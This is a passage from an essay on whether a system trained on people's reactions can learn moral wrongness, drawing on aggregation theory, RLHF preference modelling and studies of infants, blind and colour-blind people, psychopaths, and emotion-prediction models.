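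Suppose that three-quarters of cases are easy and the rest are misleading, and that each judge gets 70% of the easy cases right and 30% of the misleading ones. Each judge is then right 60% of the time overall. But a majority of 101 judges is almost always right about the easy cases and almost always wrong about the misleading ones, so it is right 75% of the time instead of 98%. If the proportions are reversed, each judge is right 40% of the time and the majority 25%, instead of 2%. Correlation therefore reduces the crowd's advantage when people are mostly right and its disadvantage when they are mostly wrong. For the more favourable case, a theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann shows that as the crowd grows, its reliability approaches the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side. In the example that limit is 75%, so no crowd,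 however large, would match the exemplar.

Discussion can sometimes spread knowledge that a count of reactions leaves out. If one onlooker knew about the old joke, she could tell the others, and they would all reconsider. Volunteers who fill in forms alone can't share what they know, so her single mild reaction would barely affect the total.

The theorem also assumes that there is a fact, independent of the vote, about which verdict is correct. Robust realists accept such facts. A simple dispositionalist can too, since what normal people are disposed to feel does not depend on who is surveyed. But on that view the shared bias is zero by definition, so the only remaining question is how large a sample the developer needs.

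### What an average hides

Suppose that 15% of people react to an act at −8 and everyone else reacts at 0. The average is −1.2, the same as if everyone had reacted at −1.2. A system that predicts only averages will therefore give the same score to an act that appals a minority and an act that slightly annoys everybody.

The people in the minority may be the ones who see what is wrong. They might be dementia nurses, who know that a confused patient often notices ridicule, or people whose own parents have been laughed at. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) describes an argument by Fleisig and colleagues that the majority of raters may be systematically wrong about a statement when it targets a group whose members are a minority of the raters. In the housing cooperative example, Peter could learn about sexism from the women he lived with. If he had lived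 with six men and one woman, an average of the household's reactions would have taught him much less.

But the 15% could also be people like Julia, whose disgust at two men kissing came from a belief she had no good reason to hold. The percentage would be the same, so distinguishing people like the nurses from people like Julia requires information about why they reacted as they did. It would count in the minority's favour if they knew something relevant about the patient that others did not, and if others became indignant once they learned it. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) describes a way of collecting some of this information. Annotators recorded one or more moral principles behind each judgment, and the researchers kept the full range of their choices.

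A statistical method can also find a knowledgeable minority. People answer a question and predict how others will answer it, and the method selects the answer that is more common than people predicted. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) illustrates it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 60% wrongly answer yes and expect 90% of people to agree, while the 40% who answer no expect 60% to say yes. The average prediction is that 78% will say yes. Only 60% do, so "no" is surprisingly popular and the method correctly selects it.

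The method works because the people who know the answer also know why others get it wrong. According to *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017), people tend, reasonably, to treat their own answer as a sample of what others think, so their predictions carry information that their votes do not. Nurses who expect most visitors to laugh at the mockery would fit this pattern. But the Julias would fit it too, because disgust at the kiss would also be surprisingly popular if 15% of people felt it and knew they were unusual, while everyone else assumed that hardly anybody did. In moral cases the method can show that a minority is larger than people think, but not that the minority is right.

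### Predicting the whole range of reactions

A system could instead predict how many people would react in each way. Its outputs would then differ between the act that appals 15% of people and the act that everybody mildly dislikes. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on all the labels people gave, instead of only the most common one, because together they better estimate what the model is supposed to predict.

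Whether a majority label or a proportion is more useful depends on what the reactions are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' own judgment to new cases, providing evidence about some fact, and exercising authority as representatives of the public. Coyne thinks a single majority label may be defensible when annotators provide evidence about an objective fact, by reasoning like Condorcet's. When the fact is what a community thinks, a proportion is better, because the disagreement is part of what the developer wants to know. A perceptualist who thinks injustice is an objective property therefore has reason to prefer the majority label, but only if the annotators' errors are mostly independent.

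Experiments on predicting disagreement have had mixed results. Muhumuza and colleagues used about 20,000 social media posts, each labelled by three people as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed about nearly half of the training posts. A model trained on majority labels matched the majority on 80% of the undisputed test posts but only 58% of the disputed ones, and a model trained on the proportion of annotators who chose each label did no better. A model that averaged the outputs of separate components for each annotator did slightly worse on the disputed posts.

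This counts less against the models than it may seem, because three other annotators might well have split two to one the other way. No model could score highly on such posts, and one that had learned the proportions perfectly would get no credit for it. The models' confidence is more informative. When they made mistakes about posts on the border between offensive and hateful, the model trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 71%, compared with 65% for the model trained on proportions and 50% for the one that modelled annotators separately. Keeping the disagreement in the data lowered the models' confidence where people were divided, although it did not make them more accurate.

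Other researchers have had more success. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) reports that modelling annotators separately matched or beat the usual methods on seven subjective tasks. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) found that grouping annotators who tend to agree and modelling each group worked even better. If the nurses in a data set reacted alike, this method could keep their view distinct even if nobody had recorded who was a nurse.

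General-purpose language models do not seem to pick up the range of people's reactions by themselves. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared four small models with people who had labelled the emotions in Reddit comments. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), the models' distance from the human labels was between 0.45 and 0.59. An older kind of model, trained on labels from the same collection, scored 0.30. Its uncertainty also matched human disagreement more closely, with a correlation of 0.47 against about 0.2 for the language models. The language models' distributions came from asking each model the same question forty times, which is quite different from asking forty people. Still, the result suggests that a developer who wants to predict disagreement needs records of individual people disagreeing.

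### Learners that outperform their teachers

A system trained to imitate people can sometimes outperform all of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in online chess games, using only games by players rated below a certain level. The training data didn't include the rules or the players' ratings. When the cap was 1000 or 1300, the trained model played at about 1500, better than any player it had learned from.

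The model can outplay the people it learned from because it in effect takes a majority vote on each move. A model that imitates many players perfectly will choose each move as often as they do, blunders included, and Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model cannot beat the best of those players. But a developer can lower the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how often it chooses anything other than its most probable output. Near zero, the model almost always plays the move that most of the players would have chosen. Weak players blunder in different ways, so a blunder is rarely the most common choice. The improvement came mainly from large gains in a few positions.

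A reaction predictor that outputs the most likely reaction to the porter has the same advantage. It doesn't get tired or hold a grudge against him, so its judgments could easily be more reliable than those of the individual volunteers who trained it. In the model above, this removes *e*. The improvement isn't guaranteed, since the chess model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' moves were less varied, so a vote had less to correct. They stress that the effect only removes errors and is not evidence of new ideas.

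In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues obtained a more dramatic result with simulated experts who wrote about an invented world. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made random mistakes about the rest, yet a model trained on the writings of 100 of them answered over 80% of questions correctly. This was possible because each question had many wrong answers. The experts' errors were scattered among them, so the right answer was still the most common. When the only options are "wrong" and "innocent", everyone who errs gives the same answer. Condorcet's theorem then implies that if each member of a large crowd is right 20% of the time, the majority verdict will almost always be mistaken.

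Abreu and colleagues accept that non-experts often share misconceptions, so they describe two other ways a model can outperform the people it learns from. One is "skill selection", in which the model benefits because experts write more about what they know. Dementia nurses, for example, presumably write more than most people about how to treat confused patients, which would give their reactions extra weight in ordinary text. But angry people may also write more than calm ones, which would give their reactions extra weight without any added expertise. A questionnaire that collects one reaction from each person removes both effects.

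In "skill generalization", the model combines facts that no single expert had together. One expert might know which town a person was born in, and another which country that town is in. A model could try something similar with the porter's act, since some people in the data may have reacted to staff who misdirected patients and others to staff who filmed them. But reactions do not combine as neatly as facts, because filming could make the misdirection much worse, or the film could turn out to be evidence for a complaint about the hospital's signs.

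Voting cannot recover an answer that nobody gave. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, took majority votes over sixteen answers to each of 150 competition mathematics questions. When the vote was wrong, often none of the sixteen answers was correct. Similarly, if an entire society felt nothing about some form of cruelty, no method of weighting its reactions would help a system trained on them recognize that the cruelty was wrong.

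### Models ranked against annotators

In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) report that AI models typically rank among the top 25% of human annotators at detecting moral values. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick using more than 250,000 annotations that nearly 700 people made of over 100,000 tweets, news extracts and Reddit comments. On average, the models missed 19% of the moral values in the texts, while people missed 53%. The models were slightly more likely than people to report a value that was absent (16% against 10%).

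The task was to identify which moral values a text expresses. For example, "My heart breaks seeing children separated from families at the border" expresses care, whether or not the reader agrees. A model could do this very well without being able to judge whether the porter did anything wrong.

The standard of correctness also came from the annotators. Skorski and Landowska used a Bayesian method that estimates two things together, the true label of each text and the reliability of each annotator. The probability that text *i* has the true label *k* is proportional to

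π<sub>*k*</sub> × θ<sub>1*k*</sub> × θ<sub>2*k*</sub> × … ,

where π<sub>*k*</sub> is how common the label is and each θ is the probability that a particular annotator would give the answer she gave if *k* were true. Annotators who usually agree with the emerging consensus count for more. The method starts from a weak assumption that people are more often right than wrong, and it added each AI model as one more annotator, so the model's own answers helped to determine the standard.

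This method is much better than a simple majority vote if annotators differ in care and skill. But multiplying the probabilities assumes that annotators' errors are independent given the true label, and a shared bias violates that assumption. If most annotators overlooked the same kind of moral language, the method would tend to label it absent and give a lower reliability estimate to anyone who noticed it. A high rank therefore shows that a model's labels are close to what careful annotators agree on. The researchers also gave an independent expert a selection of posts in which a model had identified much more moral content than people had, and the expert agreed with the model's labels for most of them. That is better evidence that people had missed something, though it rests on one person's judgment of selected posts.

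### Hidden disagreement in preference training

Developers of chatbots usually combine people's reactions in another way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, annotators choose the better of two replies, and a reward model learns to give each reply a score *u* that predicts their choices. The standard assumption is that people prefer reply A to reply B with probability

*e*<sup>*u*(A)</sup> / (*e*<sup>*u*(A)</sup> + *e*<sup>*u*(B)</sup>).

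The formula gives each reply a single score, so it treats disagreement between annotators as if it were one person's inconsistency. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input. They prove that when hidden context is present, the reward model ranks replies by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by how often people prefer it to the alternatives.

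Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. A few need that information badly. Because most users choose answers that don't mention the grant, the chatbot learns to leave it out, although mentioning it would do more good on average.

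The same thing can happen with jokes about confused patients. Suppose that 85% of annotators enjoy a reply with such a joke one point more than a plain reply, and the other 15% enjoy it eight points less. The joke leaves people worse off by 0.35 points on average, but annotators prefer it by 85 to 15. An average rating reflects how much people were hurt, though not who was hurt, while a single comparison shows neither. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot, in general, recover the average.

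*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the erasure of rare but important preferences among the expected failures of this kind of training. It also notes that annotators who understood how their choices are combined could misreport their preferences to influence the result, and their choices would then no longer be evidence of how they feel. Some choices may not reflect a preference at all, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). A large sample will remove the effect if annotators with no preference choose at random, but not if they all choose the longer reply to finish quickly, because that adds a shared bias.

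*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends training a separate model for each user, which would stop the majority from outvoting the 15%. But a model trained on only one person's reactions keeps all of that person's biases and loses the main benefit of consulting many people.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model predict a range of scores for each reply. They tested this on data in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, with no label showing which criterion had been used. They then gave the models pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. One version of the new model, which scored each reply by the bottom of its predicted range, did so 13%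 of the time and was almost as good at recognising helpful replies.

Judging replies by their worst scores would also protect the people the joke hurts, since 15% of the reactions to it are −8. However, it would protect Julia in the same way. If enough annotators shared her disgust, a chatbot trained this way would learn to avoid mentioning that two men had kissed.

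## Studies of people who learn about value or colour from others

A developer can make the reactions in her data more reliable by combining them well, but it is still unclear how much a learner who never has such reactions can gain from them. Psychologists have studied people in a partly similar position. Infants look at a parent's face before doing something that might be risky, and people born blind learn about colour from what others tell them. Some psychologists have also compared psychopaths to colour-blind people who have learned the words for colours they cannot see. How relevant each case is to the reaction predictor depends largely on what these people can perceive or feel for themselves.

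### Infants at the edge of a drop

The visual cliff is an apparatus on which an infant crawls towards an apparent drop covered by safety glass. Sorce and colleagues (1985), in *Maternal Emotional Signaling*, used it to test whether one-year-olds act on their mothers' expressions. They treated an apparent 30-centimetre drop as ambiguous because infants in pilot tests had paused at the edge and looked to their mothers. Each mother stood on the far side and posed an expression. According to *Decisions at the Brink*, 74% of the infants crossed when the face was happy and none crossed when it was fearful. Walle and colleagues report that, in the same research, infants rarely crossed when the parent showed anger, but a third crossed when the parent showed sadness.

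A sad face is unpleasant but not usually a warning, so the infants may have responded to the kind of emotion they saw and not only to whether it was negative. This conclusion is tentative because few researchers have compared negative emotions within one experiment, and Walle and colleagues say the results have often been mixed.

The mothers' expressions carried no information about the drop, because they were posed and every infant faced the same safe drop. An infant who trusted a fearful expression therefore stayed off glass that would have held her. The relay in the nursing home could fail in the same way if the onlookers pretended to be indignant.

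Infants do not always follow a caregiver's expression. I-LABS's *Visual Cliff Experiment*, a teaching page from a research institute at the University of Washington, reports that when researchers reduced the drop to a few centimetres, nearly 75% of the infants did not look at their caregiver, and those who looked and saw fear crossed anyway. This fits the principle in *Decisions at the Brink* that infants should rely on their own perception when it clearly shows an action to be safe or risky, and defer to others when it leaves them uncertain. The paper also reports that infants' experience of moving around affects how they use social information, and finds several problems with the usual interpretation of the 1985 study. One limitation of the design is that the same height may puzzle one infant and look passable to another, so the percentages show that the mothers' faces made a difference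 but not how many infants were unsure.

The reaction predictor has nothing like the infant's own view of the drop. It has learned only how people react to acts, so it cannot discount the predicted indignation on the grounds that the porter's act is harmless.

It is also unclear what the infants on the visual cliff learned. The psychologists Fabrice Clément and Daniel Dukes, who study what they call affective social learning, separate learning how to use a thing from learning how to value it. A child who watches her father open a jar learns what the lid is for, but if he looks delighted by the honey inside, she may learn that honey is worth having. An infant who stays at the edge may have come to find the drop frightening, or may only have learned not to crawl there. *Fear of Heights in Infants?* argues that researchers have confused avoidance with fear, and that infants avoid high drops because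 they perceive what their bodies can and cannot do there.

Experiments with unfamiliar objects and people provide better evidence that infants learn to value things. *Exposure to Parents' Negative Emotions as a Developmental Pathway* reports that when an adult expresses a negative emotion about something new, infants interact with it less and show more fear themselves. If the perceptual theory is right and the fear is fitting, the infant then has first-hand access to the danger, even though she needed a parent to prompt the fear. The predictor presumably cannot come to have an emotion of its own in this way, so infants are a poor guide to what a learner with no emotions could achieve.

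### Colour without sight

People born blind are a closer match because they lack the relevant experience altogether, like Mary in her black-and-white room. The National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) traces the belief that such people can never truly understand colour back to John Locke. On this view, they can learn that tomatoes are red, but only as an arbitrary fact.

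Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested this belief with 20 adults born blind and 19 sighted adults, and published the results as *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes three experiments. In the first, participants named a common colour for each of various objects and judged how likely two objects of the same kind were to share a colour. Only half of the blind participants said bananas were yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books.

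In the second experiment, blind and sighted participants imagined discovering an unknown civilisation on a remote island. Its people used green gems called "Enlies" for power and yellow devices called "Kanpas" to spray chemicals in their homes. The participants then judged whether the next object of each kind would be the same colour. Because the objects were invented, nobody could have looked them up or remembered seeing one. The two groups again reasoned alike. With real objects, the blind participants had drawn a somewhat weaker contrast between natural things and ordinary artefacts than the sighted participants had, but this difference disappeared with the invented objects. This suggests that the earlier difference arose more because the blind participants had less information about particular objects than because they understood less about why things have the colours they have.

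In the third experiment, participants explained why objects have the colours they do. About a third of each group said that natural objects just are that way, and a similar number described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For objects like stop signs, about half of each group cited convention and a quarter cited visibility. The groups differed more over artefacts whose colour serves no purpose, where 64% of one group and 44% of the other cited aesthetic choice. Participants could also give a coherent explanation for the wrong colour, as in an answer about polar bears reported in Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022).

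Bedny concludes that conversation conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts about it. This is likely partly because people seldom mention what anyone can see. People rarely tell a friend that a banana is yellow, but a parent may well explain to a child why stop signs are red.

An earlier study found that people born blind also know how colours are related. In *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, Marmor asked 16 students blind from birth, 16 who had lost their sight at about 15 and 16 sighted students to judge the similarity of colours from their names alone. In every group, a statistical analysis of the answers placed the colours in a circle, roughly in the order of the spectrum.

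However, blind people do not always use what they know about colour. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruits and vegetables, but the blind participants did not use colour when sorting the same kinds of things into groups. The paper also describes gaps in blind people's finer knowledge of how things look. Blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears larger than cows.

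The sorting result matters for anyone who tests a system by asking it moral questions. A system might correctly classify the porter's act as cruel when the manager asks about cruelty, but still give cruelty no weight when she asks it to sort the week's incidents by urgency.

A predictor trained only on ticked boxes learns about value in almost the opposite way to how these blind adults learned about colour. It receives thousands of particular reactions and no explanations, as if someone had told it the colour of one fruit after another. It may therefore do well on acts like those in its data without learning why any of them is wrong. A language model learns from text in which people explain and argue, so Kim and colleagues' results are better evidence about language models than about the predictor. The match is still imperfect, because the blind adults could also ask questions when puzzled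 and had peeled and eaten bananas themselves.

### What colour-blind men associate with colours

Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues (2021), in *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, studied the emotions that people connect with colours, a subject closer to value. They recruited 64 men with red-green colour blindness and 66 without it. For each of 12 colours, each man chose any of 20 emotions that he associated with it. About half of each group read the names of the colours and the rest saw patches. The researchers then used vision tests to set aside men who did not clearly belong to either group, leaving 49 colour-blind men and 56 others for the main comparison.

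For each of the 240 possible pairs of a colour and an emotion, the researchers compared the proportion of colour-blind men who associated the two with the proportion of men with ordinary colour vision who did. The correlation between the groups was 0.82 when the men read colour names and 0.80 when they saw colour patches. Among men with ordinary colour vision, the correlation between those who read names and those who saw patches was 0.83. Men with more severe colour blindness were no less likely to associate emotions with colours.

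Purple was an exception, with correlations below 0.1. The men with ordinary colour vision mainly associated it with positive emotions, especially love, while the colour-blind men chose a wide mixture. Earlier studies had found that people generally disagree about purple, so there may have been no clear convention for the colour-blind men to learn. The colour-blind men's associations with colour names also matched their associations with colour patches less closely (0.74) than the other men's did, which is some sign that seeing the colours mattered.

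These men had some direct experience of colour, because people with red-green colour blindness still see many colours. The patches were also the best examples of their colour categories, and the two groups named them almost identically. Jonauskaite and colleagues suggest that harder-to-name shades might reveal larger differences.

They also distinguish what people associate with a colour from what the colour does to them. Connecting yellow with joy does not mean that yellow walls make anyone joyful, and researchers have struggled to confirm popular claims such as that pink calms prisoners. Colour preferences may depend more on perception than these associations do, since an earlier study found that colour-blind people liked yellowish colours more, and bluish colours less, than other people did. A colour-blind man can thus know what yellow means to others without sharing their taste. A reaction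 predictor has learned what others feel but has no taste of its own.

A whole community could hardly be mistaken about which emotions go with yellow, so someone who matches its associations has learned everything there is to know about them. The same would be true of wrongness only if something like simple dispositionalism were correct.

### Psychopathy as blindness

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves callousness and antisocial behaviour. The psychologist Robert Hare compared the psychopath to a colour-blind driver who has learned that the top traffic light means stop. When the driver says he stopped at the red light, he means the top one. Hare thought the psychopath likewise lacks emotional experience but has learned the words other people use for it. Larsen (2020), in *Psychopathy as moral blindness*, finds the same idea in the work of the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley,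 who wrote that goodness and evil had no real meaning for his patients, and that they could say they understood but had no way of realising they did not.

If Hare and Cleckley were right, psychopaths would be the closest human equivalent of the reaction predictor. That would also support Kauppinen's prediction that psychopaths will struggle in novel situations, as the driver might if someone mounted the traffic lights sideways.

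The evidence does not support the comparison in this strong form. Larsen cites a meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues, which combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. It found subtle differences in psychopaths' moral judgments and beliefs, but no pronounced deficit. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. Studies of empathy have had mixed results and generally do not show that psychopaths lack it.

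Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012), in *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents*, found a subtle difference in how psychopaths make moral judgments. They asked 20 criminals with psychopathy and 25 without it to judge imaginary cases in which someone harmed another person on purpose, tried to and failed, did so by accident, or did nothing harmful. The two groups differed only in their judgments of the accidents, which the psychopaths considered more permissible. The study had only 45 participants, so its result needs support from other studies. The psychopaths were also not obviously mistaken. Someone who causes harm by accident may have done nothing wrong, and pity for the victim could make other people judge him too harshly.

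Larsen defends a weaker version of the comparison. Blindness comes in degrees, and many blind people can tell light from dark. Psychopaths also seem to have shallow emotions rather than none, though Larsen admits the data are unclear. Larsen starts from Jesse Prinz's theory that judging something wrong means being disposed to feel disapproval of it, and adds that the strength of the feeling determines how wrong it seems. On this account, someone whose feelings were all faint could still tell right from wrong, because even a faint feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. But they would be bad at judging how wrong things are. They would judge both stealing a sweet and a savage assault to be wrong, but see less difference between them than other people do.

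This would explain why psychopaths do well when researchers ask only whether an act is wrong. It also predicts that they will do worse when asked how wrong it is. Larsen cites several studies that hint at such a difference but says researchers have not yet explored it thoroughly, so the weaker version remains largely untested. Prinz himself instead holds that psychopaths lack moral emotions and therefore make no genuine moral judgments. Larsen thinks the evidence contradicts both claims.

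Part of the dispute is about who counts as a psychopath. The usual assessments include antisocial and criminal behaviour, so a person with normal emotions could meet the threshold. Larsen's *False-Positives in Psychopathy Assessment* proposes criteria for excluding such people from research. Including them would make psychopaths as a group look more normal than they are. But supporters of the theory could also attribute any normal result to misdiagnosis, and then no evidence could count against it. To avoid this, they would need to measure people's emotions independently and show that those with the shallowest emotions judge differently.

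Emotions are also difficult to measure. Larsen says researchers can show people a picture of a lion but cannot put a lion in the room, and someone who reacts normally to the picture might not react normally to the lion. *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?* reports that researchers are increasingly abandoning theories that explain psychopathy by impaired emotion, because psychopaths seem to make proper moral judgments. Larsen argues for reassessing those findings.

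Even if psychopaths make moral judgements as well as anyone, that would not show that a learner with no feelings could. Psychopaths may have learned from other people what is wrong, or they may rely on faint feelings of their own, and the studies do not separate these possibilities. People with no emotions at all would be a better test, but Larsen reports that the rare patients who seem to have none are mute and do not act, so researchers cannot ask them for moral judgements.

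### Where colour and value come apart

Kim and colleagues could tell that some answers about bananas were wrong, because anyone with ordinary sight can check a banana's colour. Researchers who study psychopathy have no equally uncontroversial way to check a moral judgment, so they compare psychopaths' answers with other people's. If most people share a bias, psychopaths will look impaired unless they have learned it. The colour studies show that people can learn a great deal from others about something those others perceive well. They would support a similar conclusion about wrongness if people perceived wrongness as reliably as they see colours, but none of these studies tests whether people do.

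If value can be learned at second hand at all, the most useful lesson from the blind participants is that a learner can understand a subject and still get facts about it wrong. They knew why two bananas should be the same colour, but half of them did not call bananas yellow. A language model might similarly give a good explanation of why it is wrong to humiliate confused patients, apply it to an act nobody had described before, and still misjudge a case that any visitor to the ward would recognise as cruel. A manager who wanted to catch such mistakes would have to check the model's verdicts on particular acts as well as its reasons, because a wrong answer can come with a coherent explanation, as the answer about the polar bear did.

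## Experiments on models that predict how people feel

Researchers have already built systems much like the reaction predictor. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest example, a set of computer-vision models that predict how a short video will make people feel. Later researchers asked general-purpose language models similar questions, and some have looked inside the models for traces of emotion and morality.

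### Two collections of viewers' feelings

Mazeika and colleagues first assembled Video Cognitive Empathy, a dataset of 61,046 clips of about 14 seconds each. They removed the sound so that people would react to the events and not to the music. Paid online workers watched each clip, chose the emotions it evoked most strongly from a list of 27, and rated the intensity of each from 1 to 10. The list included amusement, awkwardness and anger, the closest of the 27 to indignation. If the perceptual theory is right, the workers' reports of their own feelings about something they had just watched are better material than a volunteer's guess about how angry a two-line description would make her.

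About 13 people watched each clip, and they often disagreed. For one clip, 79% reported amusement and 7% reported empathic pain, which would be 11 and 1 of 14 viewers. The researchers didn't limit the data to clips that produced agreement because few would have remained. They also argued that the mix of reactions depends on the clip even though individuals vary. For example, fear is the most common response to a frightening film, even if some viewers don't feel it. They therefore trained the models to predict the whole distribution of reactions, including minority reactions that an average would hide.

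The best model's top prediction was among the viewers' three strongest emotions for 68.9% of the test clips. Random guessing would score about 11%, and predicting "amusement" every time would score 35.7%. This measure checks only one emotion per clip, so a model could score well without ever predicting that a lone viewer would be pained.

The second dataset, Video to Valence, uses 26,670 of the same clips. Workers saw two clips and said which was more pleasant. The researchers kept a pair only if at least eight of nine people agreed, so the dataset leaves out disagreement by design. They trained models to score each clip so that the scores predicted people's choices, using the same formula as reward models. The best model ordered 86.7% of the pairs correctly, but it ordered only 44.6% of lists of three or four clips entirely correctly, where chance is 17%.

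Models that had not first learned to recognise human actions ordered only about 63% of the pairs correctly. That makes sense if emotions need a cognitive base, since a system that cannot tell what is happening in a clip has little basis for predicting how people will feel about it.

The viewers' reports also contained more information than any single emotion did. A simple statistical model given only the amount of joy each clip had produced judged 51% of the pairs correctly, barely better than chance. Given all 27 emotions, it judged 89.6% correctly. So records of feeling can retain a good deal of information about how pleasant something was to watch. But pleasantness is not the value at issue in the nursing home. A film of the care worker's mockery might rank as pleasant if most viewers laughed at it.

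These specialised models now look dated. In the 2022 experiments, a general-purpose image model with no training on viewers' reports scored 28.4%, worse than always answering "amusement". In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues asked language models, also without special training, to rate words and photographs that large groups of people had already rated. For one set of photographs, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 for pleasantness and 0.81 for arousal (how stirring the picture was). For words, the correlations were between 0.89 and 0.93 for happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust.

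Two features of the experiment may have inflated the models' results. One set of word ratings had been public since 1999, so the models may have been trained on it. The researchers also dropped any item that triggered a model's content filter, and those items may have been among the most upsetting. They ran each model twenty times to simulate twenty participants, and its answers always varied less than people's did. In 2026, Inoshita and colleagues found that small models' answers also varied less than people's.

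### Matching the majority

*Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can work out how someone feels about what has happened to them, which is harder than rating a photograph. The test had 1,280 questions based on 20 background stories. In one story, a student called Amy wants to attend the local state college, thinks she can influence the admissions decision, and is rejected. Psychologists call her view of the event an appraisal. For example, she might see the rejection as contrary to her goals or as beyond her control.

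The researchers left out one element of the story at a time and asked 567 people and three language models to infer it from the rest. They had to choose Amy's emotion from four options when given the outcome and her appraisals, and the outcome or one of the appraisals from two options when given her emotion. The researchers scored each person by how often their answers matched the majority answer among the other participants, and each model by how often its answers matched the majority answer among people.

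| What had to be inferred | Agreement among people | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, in stories about control | 64% | 62% |
| Whether the character felt in control | 73% | 87% |
| Outcome, in stories about control | 92% | 87% |
| Outcome, in stories about safety | 76% | 89% |
| Whether the character felt safe | 70% | 61% |

On some tasks the model therefore matched the majority more often than a typical person did. It could do this without understanding Amy better than people do. A system that always gave the most popular answer would score 100% just by avoiding individual people's mistakes, as the chess models avoided individual players' blunders.

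The majority was also the only standard available, because Amy is fictional and nobody can ask her how she felt. The researchers had first labelled each story with the emotion that psychological theory predicts. In the stories about safety, people's answers matched those labels only 41% of the time, so the researchers scored the models against people's answers instead. The experiment shows that the models retained a lot of information about what people expect others to feel.

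Some questions included a picture of the character's face, which makes them more like the relay's task. Faces improved inferences about emotion by about nine percentage points overall. But when Claude 3.5 Sonnet inferred the outcome in the stories about control, adding a face reduced its score from 87% to 73%. Prompting the models to reason step by step raised agreement by about seven points. All three models are several generations old, and current ones reason much better, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best systems can do today.

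### The spectator and the sufferer

*GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024) used descriptions people had written of emotional events in their own lives. Each writer had rated their event on 21 appraisals, such as how sudden it was, how much effort it demanded and who was responsible. Five readers per description had then tried to predict the writer's ratings from the text alone. GPT-4 did the same for 1,200 descriptions.

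Tak and Gratch measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. On 20 of the 21 appraisals, GPT-4 agreed more closely with the average reader than with the author, who had lived through the event. For effort, its agreement was 0.72 with the average reader and 0.48 with the author. For pleasantness, the figures were 0.91 and 0.80. When GPT-4 had to name the author's emotion, its answers were again closer to the readers' majority choice than to the author's own.

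If this is right, GPT-4 has learned how an event looks to a spectator, which may differ from how it feels to the sufferer. But the comparison is not quite fair, because averaging five readers removes much of their individual noise, while each author gave a single, noisy rating. If we treat these figures as correlations and *r* is the agreement between individual readers, GPT-4's agreement with one reader should be about √((1 + 4*r*)/5) times its agreement with the average. For effort, this gives an estimated agreement with one reader of 0.50, barely above GPT-4's 0.48 with the author. For whether the event violated social norms, both figures are about 0.60. Much of the gap may therefore come from averaging.

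The results support a more modest conclusion. GPT-4 predicted the authors' ratings about as well as the average reader did, and slightly better on six appraisals. It had the same descriptions as the readers and did about as well as a small group of careful readers could. Its ratings didn't reflect anything the authors knew about their experiences but left out of their descriptions.

The distinction between spectator and sufferer matters for the nursing home case whether or not GPT-4 leans towards one of them. The confused patient may feel humiliated, and a visitor who sees the mockery may feel indignant. On the perceptual theory, both have first-hand access to something about the value of the act. By contrast, a volunteer who reads a description and estimates how humiliated the patient felt is judging his emotion, and she may do so without feeling anything. Tak and Gratch's readers and the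 people who answered questions about Amy were in her position. The workers who watched the videos reported their own feelings, but they too were spectators.

The patient is also the person least able to fill in a questionnaire, so a system trained on other people's estimates would repeat their typical mistakes about him. If most people think a man with dementia does not notice ridicule, the system will predict little humiliation, and no record in its data will contradict that prediction.

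Being a spectator is not obviously a handicap in judging whether someone was wronged. The patient might blame himself or be too frightened to feel wronged, while a visitor sees clearly that he was. But even Adam Smith's impartial spectator has to be well informed, which includes knowing what the experience was like for the patient.

### Emotion concepts inside a model

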